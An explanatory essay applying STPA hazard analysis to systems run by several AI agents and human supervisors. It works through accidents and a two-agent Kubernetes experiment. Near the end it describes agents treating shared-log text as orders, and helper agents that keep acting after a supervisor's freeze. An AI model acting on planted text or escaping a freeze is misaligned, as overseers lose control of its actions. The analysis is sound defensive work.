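# Hazard analysis for systems commanded by several AI agents and human supervisors

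## Controllers, hazards and the four steps of STPA

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. They apply it to aircraft, power plants, cars and medical devices, preferably while the design can still be changed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed with her students and colleagues. An analyst using STPA examines the commands that people and machines can give to a system and works out the conditions under which each command would be dangerous. This focus on commands makes STPA a candidate for systems in which several AI agents and several people control the same equipment.

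In this kind of analysis, an AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, for instance to restart a server or edit a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses another call.

A company might run its website on a cluster of servers managed by three agents. One releases new versions of the site's software, another adds and removes servers as traffic rises and falls, and the third diagnoses and repairs faults. Two on-call engineers supervise the agents and can refuse a release, stop an agent, or log in and type commands themselves. All five can therefore change the same servers, but none of them sees everything the others do. The repair agent might take a faulty server out of service in the same minute that the scaling agent removes a healthy one because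 traffic is low. Each action would be correct on its own, but together they could leave too few servers to carry the load.

### The control loop

A controller is anything that issues commands to change the state of something else, such as a person, a conventional program or an AI agent. The controlled process is the thing it commands, such as an aircraft, a server cluster or a code repository. The controller sends commands, which the STPA literature calls control actions, to the process and receives feedback about the process's state. The controller has a process model, meaning what it believes about the process and its surroundings, and a decision rule that picks a command based on those beliefs.

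Leveson and Thomas (2018) use an airliner's automatic brake as the running example in their STPA handbook. When the aircraft lands, sensors report weight on the wheels and wheel speed, and the brake controller updates its process model from "in flight" to "landed". Its decision rule is to brake after a landing if the crew has armed the system, so it sends the brake command. The brakes slow the wheels, and the sensors report the falling wheel speed to the controller as feedback. On a wet runway, though, the wheels may skim over the water and turn too slowly for the controller to register a landing. Its process model then wrongly stays at "in flight", and the controller withholds the brake command even though its decision rule is working as designed.

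"Belief" is a convenient term here and implies nothing about minds. In a conventional program, the process model may be a few stored variables. In a person, it is what psychologists call a mental model. In an AI agent, it consists largely of the text given to the language model (instructions, earlier tool results, messages from others) and what that model learned in training, so it is much harder to inspect than a variable.

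### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system will not accept, such as death, environmental damage, a failed mission, leaked data or a long outage. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant, where the loss is deaths in a nearby town. These deaths depend on a release of radioactive material, the wind and the town's location, but the plant's engineers control only the release. The release is therefore the hazard, even if the wind carries the material away from the town.

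The definition excludes many things people casually call hazards. "Brake failure" does not qualify because it names a component and a cause, while a hazard describes the state of the whole system. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify either, because nobody wants to prevent it, even though it could end in a loss. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, since the list of hazards is supposed to define what unsafe means.

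### Why component failures are not enough

Older methods of hazard analysis take component failures as their input. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system, considers how each can fail, and traces the effects upward. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works downward through "and" and "or" branches to the failures that could produce it. If the probability of each failure is known, the analyst can combine them into a probability for the system. This works well for something like a pressure tank, which can give way when moisture corrodes and weakens the metal. But as Leveson and Thomas point out, the calculation assumes that parts behave the same in isolation as in the whole system and that failures follow a probability distribution. A design error in software does not fit the second assumption, because it produces the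 same wrong output every time the same conditions recur, although the program has not broken in any ordinary sense.

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that these methods assume reliable components make a safe system, which was true of relatively simple electromechanical machines but is no longer true of systems full of software and human decisions. Her alternative account of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as its controllers enforce certain constraints on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when control is inadequate to enforce these constraints, which can result from a broken part, but also from a missing requirement, a late message, or two sound components that interact badly.

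Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost during its descent on 3 December 1999, is the standard example with a single controller. JPL managed the mission, and its Special Review Board concluded in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the probable cause was software that shut down the descent engines too early.

The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over. Each of the three legs therefore carried a sensor for ground contact. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and counted two touchdown readings in a row from any one leg as a landing. At an altitude of about 1,500 metres the legs swung out, and the movement produced brief false signals. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two consecutive readings, and in ground tests the average signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software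 stored the result as a touchdown. The engines kept running at first because the shutdown command was blocked until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres.

About a minute later the radar did so. The software then ran a health check on the sensors, which by now correctly showed no contact with the ground, and they passed. But it had never cleared the stored touchdown. With a touchdown on record, the sensors judged healthy and the block lifted, every condition for shutdown was met. The engines stopped, and the lander fell the rest of the way and hit the surface at roughly 20 metres per second.

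This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board could not rule out other causes, although it had little doubt about this one. Engineers later deployed the legs of a sister craft twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times the signals would have triggered the shutdown.

If the reconstruction is right, no part of the lander broke. The engines responded correctly to their command, the engineers already knew from tests that the sensors gave false signals when the legs moved, and the software met its written specification. But that specification omitted a system requirement that prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). Another requirement, meant to keep the load on the processor even, led the programmers to start reading the sensors well before then. The resulting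 software violated the intent of the system requirements. Two weeks after a test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, reviewers went through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors and did not consider the signals. The project for the 2001 lander fixed the fault by adding one line of code to reset the stored value.

### The four steps

STPA turns the STAMP view of accidents into a procedure. The first step is to decide what the analysis should prevent. Stakeholders name the losses, and the analyst derives from them a short list of hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, each linked to the losses it can lead to. For the lander, the loss to prevent is that of the spacecraft and its mission. One hazard (H-1) is that the lander nears the ground too fast to survive, and another (H-2) is that it overturns on landing. The analyst then restates each hazard as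 a safety constraint, which is a rule that the design must enforce. For H-1, the constraint is that the lander must not exceed a survivable speed near the ground. Constraints can also cover cases where prevention fails. For example, if two aircraft come too close, the system must detect this and keep them from colliding.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of all controllers and processes with the commands and feedback that run between them. Controllers with more authority go higher on the page, so commands point down and feedback points up. The lander's diagram can be tiny, with the software at the top, the lander and its engines below, a shutdown command going down, and readings from the legs and the radar coming up. Analysts start with a coarse diagram, perhaps with a whole flight crew as one box, and add detail later. They use a controller's responsibilities to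 work out what feedback it needs. For example, a controller that must cut the engines at touchdown has to know whether the lander is on the ground, so it needs some signal of ground contact. An arrow means only that a channel for a command or a report exists. Analysts consider in the later steps whether anyone obeys the command or sends the report on time.

The third step is to identify unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a command that leads to a hazard in a stated context. This can happen in four ways, shown below for the airliner's brake, with examples from Leveson and Thomas, and for the lander's engine shutdown.

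| How the command is unsafe | Automatic brake | Engine shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld when needed | No braking while the aircraft rolls out after landing | Engines keep firing after touchdown |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Braking during a normal takeoff | Engines stop while the lander is in the air |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown |
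| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Not applicable: the command has no duration |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. The types also cover commands that carry a quantity or a direction, since braking too little, or on one side only, counts as giving a hazardous command. However, the completeness applies only to the types, so an analyst can consider all four and still overlook the context in which one of them matters.

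A well-formed UCA is a sentence with five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. For the lander, it might read "The flight software (controller) gives (type) the engine shutdown command (command) while the lander is above the surface (context) [H-1]." Beginners often get the context wrong. It has to describe the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. The phrase "when the software wrongly believes it has landed" does not belong in the sentence because it describes a cause of the unsafe command, and including it would hide all the other possible causes. A UCA also stays on the list when a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail. Each UCA then yields a constraint on its controller, in this case that the flight software must not give the shutdown command while the lander is above the surface.

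In the fourth step the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would not take effect. A safe command may have no effect because it gets lost on the way, a valve sticks, or the process responds too slowly. An unsafe command can come from a physical fault in the controller, a flawed decision rule, an unsafe order from another controller or a wrong process model. If the process model is wrong, the analyst also has to explain why. The feedback may have been false, late, or correct but misread, or the design may never have provided for it. In the airliner's brakes, for example, the measured wheel speed can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working, and the controller may misread this correct feedback as a sign that the aircraft has stopped.

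This last step has long been the least orderly of the four. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) responds to a complaint that it feels ad hoc by sorting scenarios into four classes. One covers controllers that give an unsafe command despite correct feedback, and another covers controllers misled by bad feedback. He reports that the stricter format often reveals previously unknown flaws, but requires more rules and a longer training course. The lander fits both of these classes at different moments. The feedback was false when the legs swung out, but by the time the software commanded shutdown, the sensors were reading correctly and only the stored value was wrong. Better sensors would have removed the first problem. For the second, Thomas derives a requirement, missing from the real software, that the engine must not be shut down without an active landing signal.

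Thomas adds that the lander's safety assessment overlooked this requirement because it relied on fault trees and FMEA-type methods. However, after NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior specialists drew up a fault tree for the landing, and according to the JPL Special Review Board it did include a premature touchdown signal. The team was reassured by the contractor's description of how the software worked and how it had been tested, but that description was wrong. A fault tree could evidently include the right event without leading anyone to trace the stored value through the code. An example written up a quarter of a century later, with the answer known, cannot show whether an STPA in 1998 would have done so. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, at lower cost, but they developed the method, and the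 claim needs independent measurement.

The lander had one controller and one stored value that could be wrong. When several controllers share a process, each has its own process model, which has to cover the other controllers as well as the process. Leveson and Thomas see a case for such arrangements, since several operators who can each abort a dangerous operation will act faster than a chain of command. But they also warn that responsibility becomes diffuse and each controller starts to rely on assumptions about what the others are doing.

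## Accidents in which no component failed

Commands from different controllers combined dangerously in a mid-air collision in 2002, a cloud outage in 2025 and an experiment with two AI agents in 2026. A useful comparison covers who could command what, what the controllers believed, which commands combined, and whether every part met its specification. It is only roughly true of these three events that nothing failed, as people often say of such events.

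### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute almost second by second from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer.

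The pilots could receive orders to climb or descend from two sources. One was an air traffic controller in Zurich, because Germany had delegated that airspace to Switzerland. The other was TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), a computer on each aircraft that tracks others nearby through their radio transponders. At cruising altitude, TCAS announces traffic about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and orders a climb or descent at about 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

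The pilots flew the aircraft, so they had to choose if TCAS and the controller gave conflicting orders. TCAS and the controller had no direct connection. The TCAS equipment included a data link that could report its orders to the ground, but nobody had activated it yet, so the controller could learn of a TCAS order only if a pilot told him by radio.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles.

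| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet; the message takes almost eight seconds |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
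| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. Both aircraft are descending, less than 100 feet apart in height |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller believed the Boeing was still level at 36,000 feet. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to a neighbouring screen, where he was guiding a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen.

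In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. While they disagreed, nobody acknowledged the controller's order, so he repeated it, which ended the discussion. He also told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which made descending seem correct, and said it was to their right when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS command within two seconds. They were on the same radio frequency as the Tupolev and could in principle have heard the controller tell it to descend.

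The two commands that brought the aircraft together were both orders to descend, one from the controller to the Tupolev and the other from TCAS to the Boeing. Most of the attention goes to the contradictory orders in the Tupolev's cockpit. Either source of orders might have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it alone. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first TCAS orders would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had obeyed accurately. Under the controller's orders alone, the Boeing would have stayed level and passed above the Tupolev, which had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. This estimate is a simple subtraction and assumes the Tupolev would have flown the same path. The controller's order also came too late to preserve the separation that the rules required. The BFU puts the last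 adequate moment for it at 21:33:49, a minute earlier.

TCAS itself worked as designed, and the BFU found that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly. Whether the Tupolev's crew did what their specification required is less clear, because their flight manual gave conflicting guidance. It described visual lookout and obedience to air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument. It listed the response to a TCAS climb order as a recommendation, but prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. International rules also conflicted, since one document told pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order and another left them full authority to use their own judgement. The BFU names the crew's continued descent as an immediate cause of the accident and the incomplete, partly contradictory regulations as a systemic one.

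Much of the ground equipment was out of service that night. Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors in the control system, so the controller's radar was in a fallback mode without visual conflict warnings. An audible warning sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. The main telephone lines were switched off and the backup had a technical defect. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on the backup, which distracted him while the two aircraft converged. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, without success. A second Zurich controller was resting, which management had allowed on quiet nights for years.

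At least one component, the backup telephone, did fail at Überlingen. Its failure helps explain why the controller's order came so late, but not why he and TCAS were able to issue incompatible orders. TCAS is meant for exactly this situation, in which a controller notices a conflict late.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The same difficulty can arise in software alone. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, became unable to make new connections to a database service called DynamoDB in its northern Virginia region, US-EAST-1. The company's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), is less independent than an accident bureau's report but unusually specific about how this happened.

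Programs find DynamoDB by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the network addresses of machines that can answer. AWS updates these DNS records automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which machines each name should point to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. Any of the three can replace the plan for any name. AWS runs each copy independently in a separate group of data centres so that updates continue if one group fails.

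Shortly before the outage, one Enactor picked up a plan and confirmed that it was newer than the plan in force. An Enactor makes this check once, before it works through the list of names. This Enactor ran into unusually long delays, and while it was retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans. A faster Enactor applied one of them to every name on the list, then started a clean-up routine that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.

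At that point the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. The clean-up routine then deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date, although it was now the plan in use. This removed every address behind the name. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

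The slow Enactor's information was correct when it made its check. By the time it acted, that information had become a stale read, meaning a value that a controller still relies on after another controller has changed it. The clean-up routine assumed that a very old plan could not be in use, which would have been true if the slow Enactor had not just put one back.

If the Enactors had taken turns, nothing would have gone wrong. If the slow one had gone first, the fast one would have replaced its old plan with the newer one. If the fast one had gone first, the slow one's initial check would have shown that its plan was out of date.

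AWS restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but other services that depend on DynamoDB had developed their own problems, and the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m.

Each step in this sequence followed the design. The check ran, the Enactor retried as intended, and the clean-up routine deleted what it was programmed to delete. The mechanism that protects names from conflicting updates also worked, but it ensures only that a name receives one complete plan at a time, not that the plan is the latest one. AWS still calls the cause a "latent defect" and a "latent race condition", a programming fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The company disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the fault before turning them back on.

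The two extra Enactors protect against the loss of an Enactor, so an analyst who counts component failures would count them as a safeguard. But no Enactor was lost in this outage, which required two of them to be working at once.

### A bad release on a Kubernetes cluster

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clash between two AI agents that is small enough to follow completely. The agents worked on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of machines. Each program has a deployment, which specifies the packaged version of the software to run (its image) and the number of copies.

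A faulty update had put the wrong image on three deployments. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image, a task taken from a published set of test problems. Agent B had to prepare a canary, which is a trial deployment that receives a small share of user traffic before a wider release. The canary was for one of the three deployments, a service called geo, and B had to give it the same image that geo was running.

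Both agents could read the state of the whole cluster. Agent A changed only existing deployments and agent B only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object.

| Seconds | Action | What the agent then believes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | A lists the deployments | geo and two others have the wrong image |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | This is the image the canary should have |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with that image | The canary matches geo |
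| 8.2 | A restores the correct image on the three deployments | Every affected deployment is repaired |

Both agents reported success, although the canary was still on the bad image. The times are somewhat doubtful, because Lyu and colleagues elsewhere put A's repair of geo at 15.7 seconds, in a rerun whose first 15 seconds they describe as identical. But the argument depends only on the order of events, which is the same in both versions.

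If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up on the good image. If A goes first, it repairs geo, and B then reads the good image and builds the canary on it. If B goes first, it builds the canary on the bad image, but A's list then contains four faulty deployments, including the canary, and A repairs them all.

The run fits neither order. B read geo's image before A repaired it, so B would have to come first, but A listed the deployments before B created the canary, so A would also have to come first. Database engineers call a concurrent run serializable if it gives the same result as some order in which the participants acted one at a time. This run was not serializable, even though everything each agent read was accurate at the time.

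The bad canary harmed nobody because it had been set up with zero copies, so it was not running and received no traffic. In STPA's terms, the cluster was in a hazardous state but the loss had not happened. It would have happened if the next release had sent users to the canary before anyone noticed the problem, and a deployment with zero copies sets off no alarms to alert them.

Lyu and colleagues say that neither agent made an error of reasoning and that a stronger model would not have acted differently. That seems a little generous to A. Its closing check listed the new canary, but A decided that the canary was outside the incident it had to fix. An agent that interpreted "every affected deployment" more broadly might have looked at the canary's image and corrected it. B had no reason to look again once its canary matched geo.

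The experiment also cannot show how common such clashes are, because it used one of ten pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues chose so that the agents would interfere with each other. Without coordination, only 13% of the trials on those pairs ended in a correct state. This suggests that clashes are easy to provoke, but pairs of tasks in ordinary use would presumably conflict much less often.

### Boundary areas and overlap areas

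Leveson identifies two kinds of area where coordination between controllers tends to break down. In a boundary area, the territories of several controllers meet and no controller is clearly responsible, so a command the system needs may never come. In an overlap area, several controllers are responsible for the same thing and may give conflicting commands.

The AWS outage began in an overlap area, because three Enactors had equal authority over the same records. It lasted so long partly because of a boundary area. Once the active plan had disappeared, none of the automated components could correct the records, so engineers had to do it, and they first needed 50 minutes to work out what had happened.

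Überlingen also involved an overlap, because the controller and a computer, TCAS, could both order a change of height. The international rules were meant to divide the responsibility. Once a crew leaves its assigned path to follow a TCAS order, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre until the crew reports that it has returned. For this to work, the controller has to know that the crew is following TCAS. The Boeing had already begun to follow TCAS when the controller repeated his order to the Tupolev, so under the rules he was no longer responsible for separating the two. He did not know this, because the Boeing's crew did not report its descent until 23 seconds after the TCAS order, and he missed the report.

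The control room also had a boundary problem. A system manager and a coordinator from management were there as extra staff because of the technical work. No directive defined their special tasks, and the controller did not know why they were there. He assumed that the system manager's shift had ended and that he had to take over the work himself. According to the BFU, the system manager could have suggested another way to make the telephone call.

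The canary fits better as a boundary case than as an overlap, even though two agents were changing one cluster. B regarded the canary as finished and A regarded it as somebody else's, so after A repaired geo, nobody had the task of bringing the canary into line with it. A common remedy is to give each agent its own set of objects to change, but as Lyu and colleagues point out, the two agents already kept to separate objects and the anomaly still occurred. Separating the agents removes the overlap in what they write, but it leaves the boundary and perhaps makes it easier to overlook.

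### Is a design flaw a failure?

A reader could fairly object that many things failed in these three accounts. A check that can go out of date before anyone uses it is a bad check, and AWS itself calls the result a defect. A collision-avoidance system whose orders never reach air traffic control has a gap, and a flight manual that contradicts itself is faulty. If "failure" includes such flaws, then almost no accident happens without one, and the older methods need only a longer list of things that can fail.

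The usual reply relies on the narrower meaning of "failure" in reliability engineering, where a component fails when it no longer does what its specification requires. With a design flaw, the component meets its specification and the result is still dangerous. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing a part with a perfect copy built to the same specification. At Überlingen, a new backup telephone would have worked and might have left the controller enough time to spot the conflict. But a new Enactor would have made the same single check and, given the same delays, written the same old plan over the new one, and adding spares would not have helped either.

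Better or duplicate parts are a sensible remedy for the telephone problem, but they would not help with the Enactors. An analyst who calls both problems "failures" may not notice this difference, so the narrow meaning of the word is worth keeping.

The objection still has some force. An analyst using FMEA could list "Enactor applies an outdated plan" as a way in which an Enactor can fail and trace the effects from there. But looking at one Enactor at a time gives the analyst little reason to think of that entry, because the plan becomes outdated through the work of the Planner and another Enactor. The canary case is harder still, since B was meant to create a deployment that matches geo. A method that starts from the commands of several controllers at least directs attention to such interactions. As with the lander, though, accounts written after the event cannot show that analysts would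 have found the problem beforehand.

The claim that no component failed can also be used as an excuse. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* identified Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, as the party most widely criticised in the final report, and Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. STAMP is compatible with these findings, since a broken telephone or an understaffed night shift can make control inadequate just as contradictory orders can.

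At Überlingen the two kinds of problem needed separate fixes. A working telephone and a second controller at the screens would have made a late order less likely, but TCAS and the controller could still have issued incompatible orders the next time an order came late. A change to the TCAS software, developed before the accident, addressed this conflict directly. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, it would have reversed the original TCAS orders during the encounter and separated the aircraft, provided the Boeing's crew followed the new order.

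## Mapping who may command what

To find such conflicts before an accident, an analyst needs a control structure that covers everyone with access to the process. The Mars lander's diagram was a single loop, but a diagram with several controllers also has to show which of them can give the same command, how they communicate, and what each one learns about the others' actions.

### Four controllers and one cluster

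The Kubernetes cluster with the bad canary is small enough to map completely, so it serves as the worked example from here on. The repair agent is the one that restored the images, and the release agent is the one that created the canary. Two people supervise them. An on-call engineer responds to faults at any hour, and a release manager decides when a new version goes to users. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues involved only the agents. The two people and the division of powers among the four were added for illustration.

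Four commands matter in this example. The agents used two of them, "set image" and "create canary", in the experiment. "Freeze changes" orders both agents to stop altering the cluster, and "approve release" lets the release agent send users to a new version.

The analyst puts the cluster at the bottom of the page because it commands nothing. The two agents go side by side above it, since neither can command the other. The release manager goes above the release agent. The on-call engineer goes above both agents because she can freeze them. She can also log in and set an image herself, which makes her the repair agent's equal for that command, so the analyst draws a second arrow from her directly to the cluster.

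Horizontal lines stand for direct communication between controllers. In the run that produced the bad canary, the agents had no such line, and each could learn about the other's work only by reading the cluster. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) includes these links in a general diagram for shared processes and divides each controller's process model into four parts: the process, the controller's collaborators, any other controllers, and the environment. The release agent knew which image geo was running, so the part about the process was accurate. The part about other controllers was the problem, because it didn't include the repair agent's earlier finding that this image was faulty.

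### Who can give a command and who has to

The next step is to set the commands against the controllers in a table and mark the weak points.

| Command | Repair agent | Release agent | On-call engineer | Release manager | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set image | Gives | Gives | Gives | – | Overlap: three controllers can change the same deployment. Gap: nobody has to update a canary when the original changes |
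| Create canary | – | Gives | – | – | Missing feedback: the repair agent gets no notice of a new canary |
| Freeze changes | Receives | Receives | Gives | Gives | Overlap: either person can order a freeze. Gap: nobody has to lift it |
| Approve release | – | Receives | – | Gives | Missing feedback: the release manager gets no report of repairs |

The "set image" row contains both an overlap and a gap. Three controllers may change the canary's image, but none of them has to when geo's image changes. An analyst who looks only for commands without an owner would miss this gap, so it helps to go through the table twice, first for who may give each command and then for who must give it and when.

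An overlap may be justified. If the repair agent breaks down, somebody else has to be able to restore an image, and a company has good reason to let more than one person order a freeze. At this stage the analyst uses the marks only to decide where to look more closely.

Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), develops the framework into a full method called STPA-Teaming and adds transfers and mismatches of authority to gaps and overlaps. Authority is transferred, for example, when an engineer's shift ends during a freeze. If the handover is unclear, both the old and the new engineer may believe they are in charge of the freeze, or neither may.

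A mismatch exists when one controller has the authority to do something and another is responsible for the outcome. The release agent creates canaries, for example, but the release manager answers for what users receive. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) observes that such a mismatch creates extra work because the responsible party must monitor the other. In the paper's example, some versions of an automated hover mode for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft could require the pilot to check the displays and the automation frequently.

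The release manager needs a feedback arrow from each canary, although an arrow does not guarantee that anyone pays attention to the feedback. Neogi and colleagues point out that an often-cited report on human abilities found people to be poor at passive monitoring, not at monitoring in general. If that is right, a release manager who has to compare the canary's image with geo's before approving a release is more likely to notice a discrepancy than one who receives a stream of notifications.

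### Seven dimensions and nine dynamics

Two systems with identical tables of who has authority can still behave very differently. Kopeikin and colleagues describe the structure of each interaction between controllers along seven dimensions. The last column below shows how these dimensions apply to the two agents in the worked example.

| Dimension | Possible values | Repair agent and release agent |
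|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Human–human, human–machine, machine–machine | Machine–machine |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, mixed | Peer |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Disconnected, apart from the shared cluster |
| Information exchange | Active (messages), passive (observation), none (prediction) | Passive |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed |
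| Developmental origins | Designed together, or meeting in the field | Meeting in the field, if they come from different suppliers |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Cooperative |

These values apply to a pair of controllers, not the whole system. For instance, the engineer and the repair agent form a human–machine pair with a mixed hierarchy, and they exchange messages.

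Developmental origins may be the easiest dimension to overlook, because an organisation chart does not show them. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) points out that cooperating vehicles may come from different companies yet depend on each other to work properly. Similarly, two AI agents from different suppliers might each have a sensible rule for when to wait, but the two rules could still leave both agents waiting because neither supplier tested its agent with the other.

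One diagram by Kopeikin and colleagues shows ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems than the TCAS at Überlingen, with a horizontal line between the computers on the two aircraft. TCAS already had this link in 2002, but it had no link to the air traffic controller. An analyst who recorded the dimensions for every pair of controllers, including unconnected pairs, would at least have had to note that this link was missing.

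The framework also contains nine "dynamics", which are ways controllers work together. They appear below in plain words, with examples from the cluster.

| Dynamic | What it means | Example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers communicate directly to fit their actions together | The release agent asks the repair agent about geo before copying its image |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies a command or feedback that completes another's loop | The repair agent restores an image, and the release agent measures whether errors fall |
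| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent where their tasks depend on the same facts | Both agents work from the same list of faulty images |
| Shared authority | Two or more controllers may give the same command to the same process | Either agent can set geo's image |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands the right to give a command to another | After two failed repairs, the repair agent hands geo over to the engineer |
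| Dynamic authority | The commands a controller may give change with the situation | The release agent may not set images during an outage |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The ranking of controllers changes | During an outage, the repair agent can give orders to the release agent |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers or processes join or leave while the system runs | A second repair agent starts when faults pile up |
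| Dynamic connectivity | Channels between controllers and processes appear or disappear | The agents' message service fails, so they can only observe the cluster |

An analyst can show lateral coordination or shared authority on a fixed diagram. Dynamic membership is harder to show because it changes the diagram. The analyst can draw a separate version for each important situation, such as normal operation and an outage. Kopeikin builds all nine dynamics into the control structure so that the analyst has to consider each one later, when looking for unsafe combinations of commands and their causes.

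Kopeikin and colleagues tried out the framework by classifying 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Some were between people only, and others involved at least one machine. Both groups included interactions from systems in service and from proposed ones. The examples include drone light shows, formation flying, drone swarms, and ground stations that would assist an airline pilot flying alone.

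The study found that designers are planning systems with these dynamics, and that the unfielded systems in the sample had more complex interactions than the fielded ones. Among systems with machine controllers, the unfielded ones were structurally closer to human teams in some respects, and the fielded ones in others.

Kopeikin and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent all systems. Published work probably favours novel ideas, and designers may drop ambitious features from a proposal before certification. The study gives some reason to expect more of these interactions in aerospace, but does not show how common they are or will become.

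### Commands that bypass the diagram

An analyst usually starts from design documents and job descriptions, which describe how people intended the system to work, but practice can differ. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* reports unclear roles, degraded communication and misaligned intent between human operators and autonomous agents, all observed during multi-drone missions in a Norwegian certification programme. AI agents on a server cluster add several ways for commands to travel by routes the documents don't show.

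If both agents log in to the cluster with the same account, that account needs every permission that either agent needs. The repair agent can then create canaries, even though the authority table has a dash in that cell. If the cluster's log records only the account, an engineer also cannot tell from it which agent changed an image. The analyst should therefore fill in the table from the permissions that the cluster enforces, not from the agents' instructions, which may cover much less than the agents are able to do.

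A configuration file can also carry a command. Suppose the repair agent looks up the correct image for each deployment in a file. Anyone who edits the file decides what the agent will install. The installation may happen days later, and the editor may not know that the agent reads the file. A developer who can edit the file is therefore a controller of the cluster and belongs on the diagram.

Messages between agents can be hard to classify as feedback or commands. For example, the repair agent might write in a shared log that geo needs its previous image. A conventional program would normally store this entry as data, but a language model receives it as text together with its instructions and may act on it as an order. A horizontal line that the analyst drew to show information may therefore also carry commands, although neither agent has formal authority over the other.

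The diagram goes out of date fastest when agents start other agents. A repair agent facing 30 faulty deployments might start a helper for each one, and the helpers might use its credentials. The cluster would then have 30 more controllers. If the engineer orders a freeze, the repair agent may obey while its helpers, which never received the order, keep setting images. The diagram would still show a single arrow from the engineer to the repair agent, with no sign that the freeze had failed.

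### Drawing a system that changes itself

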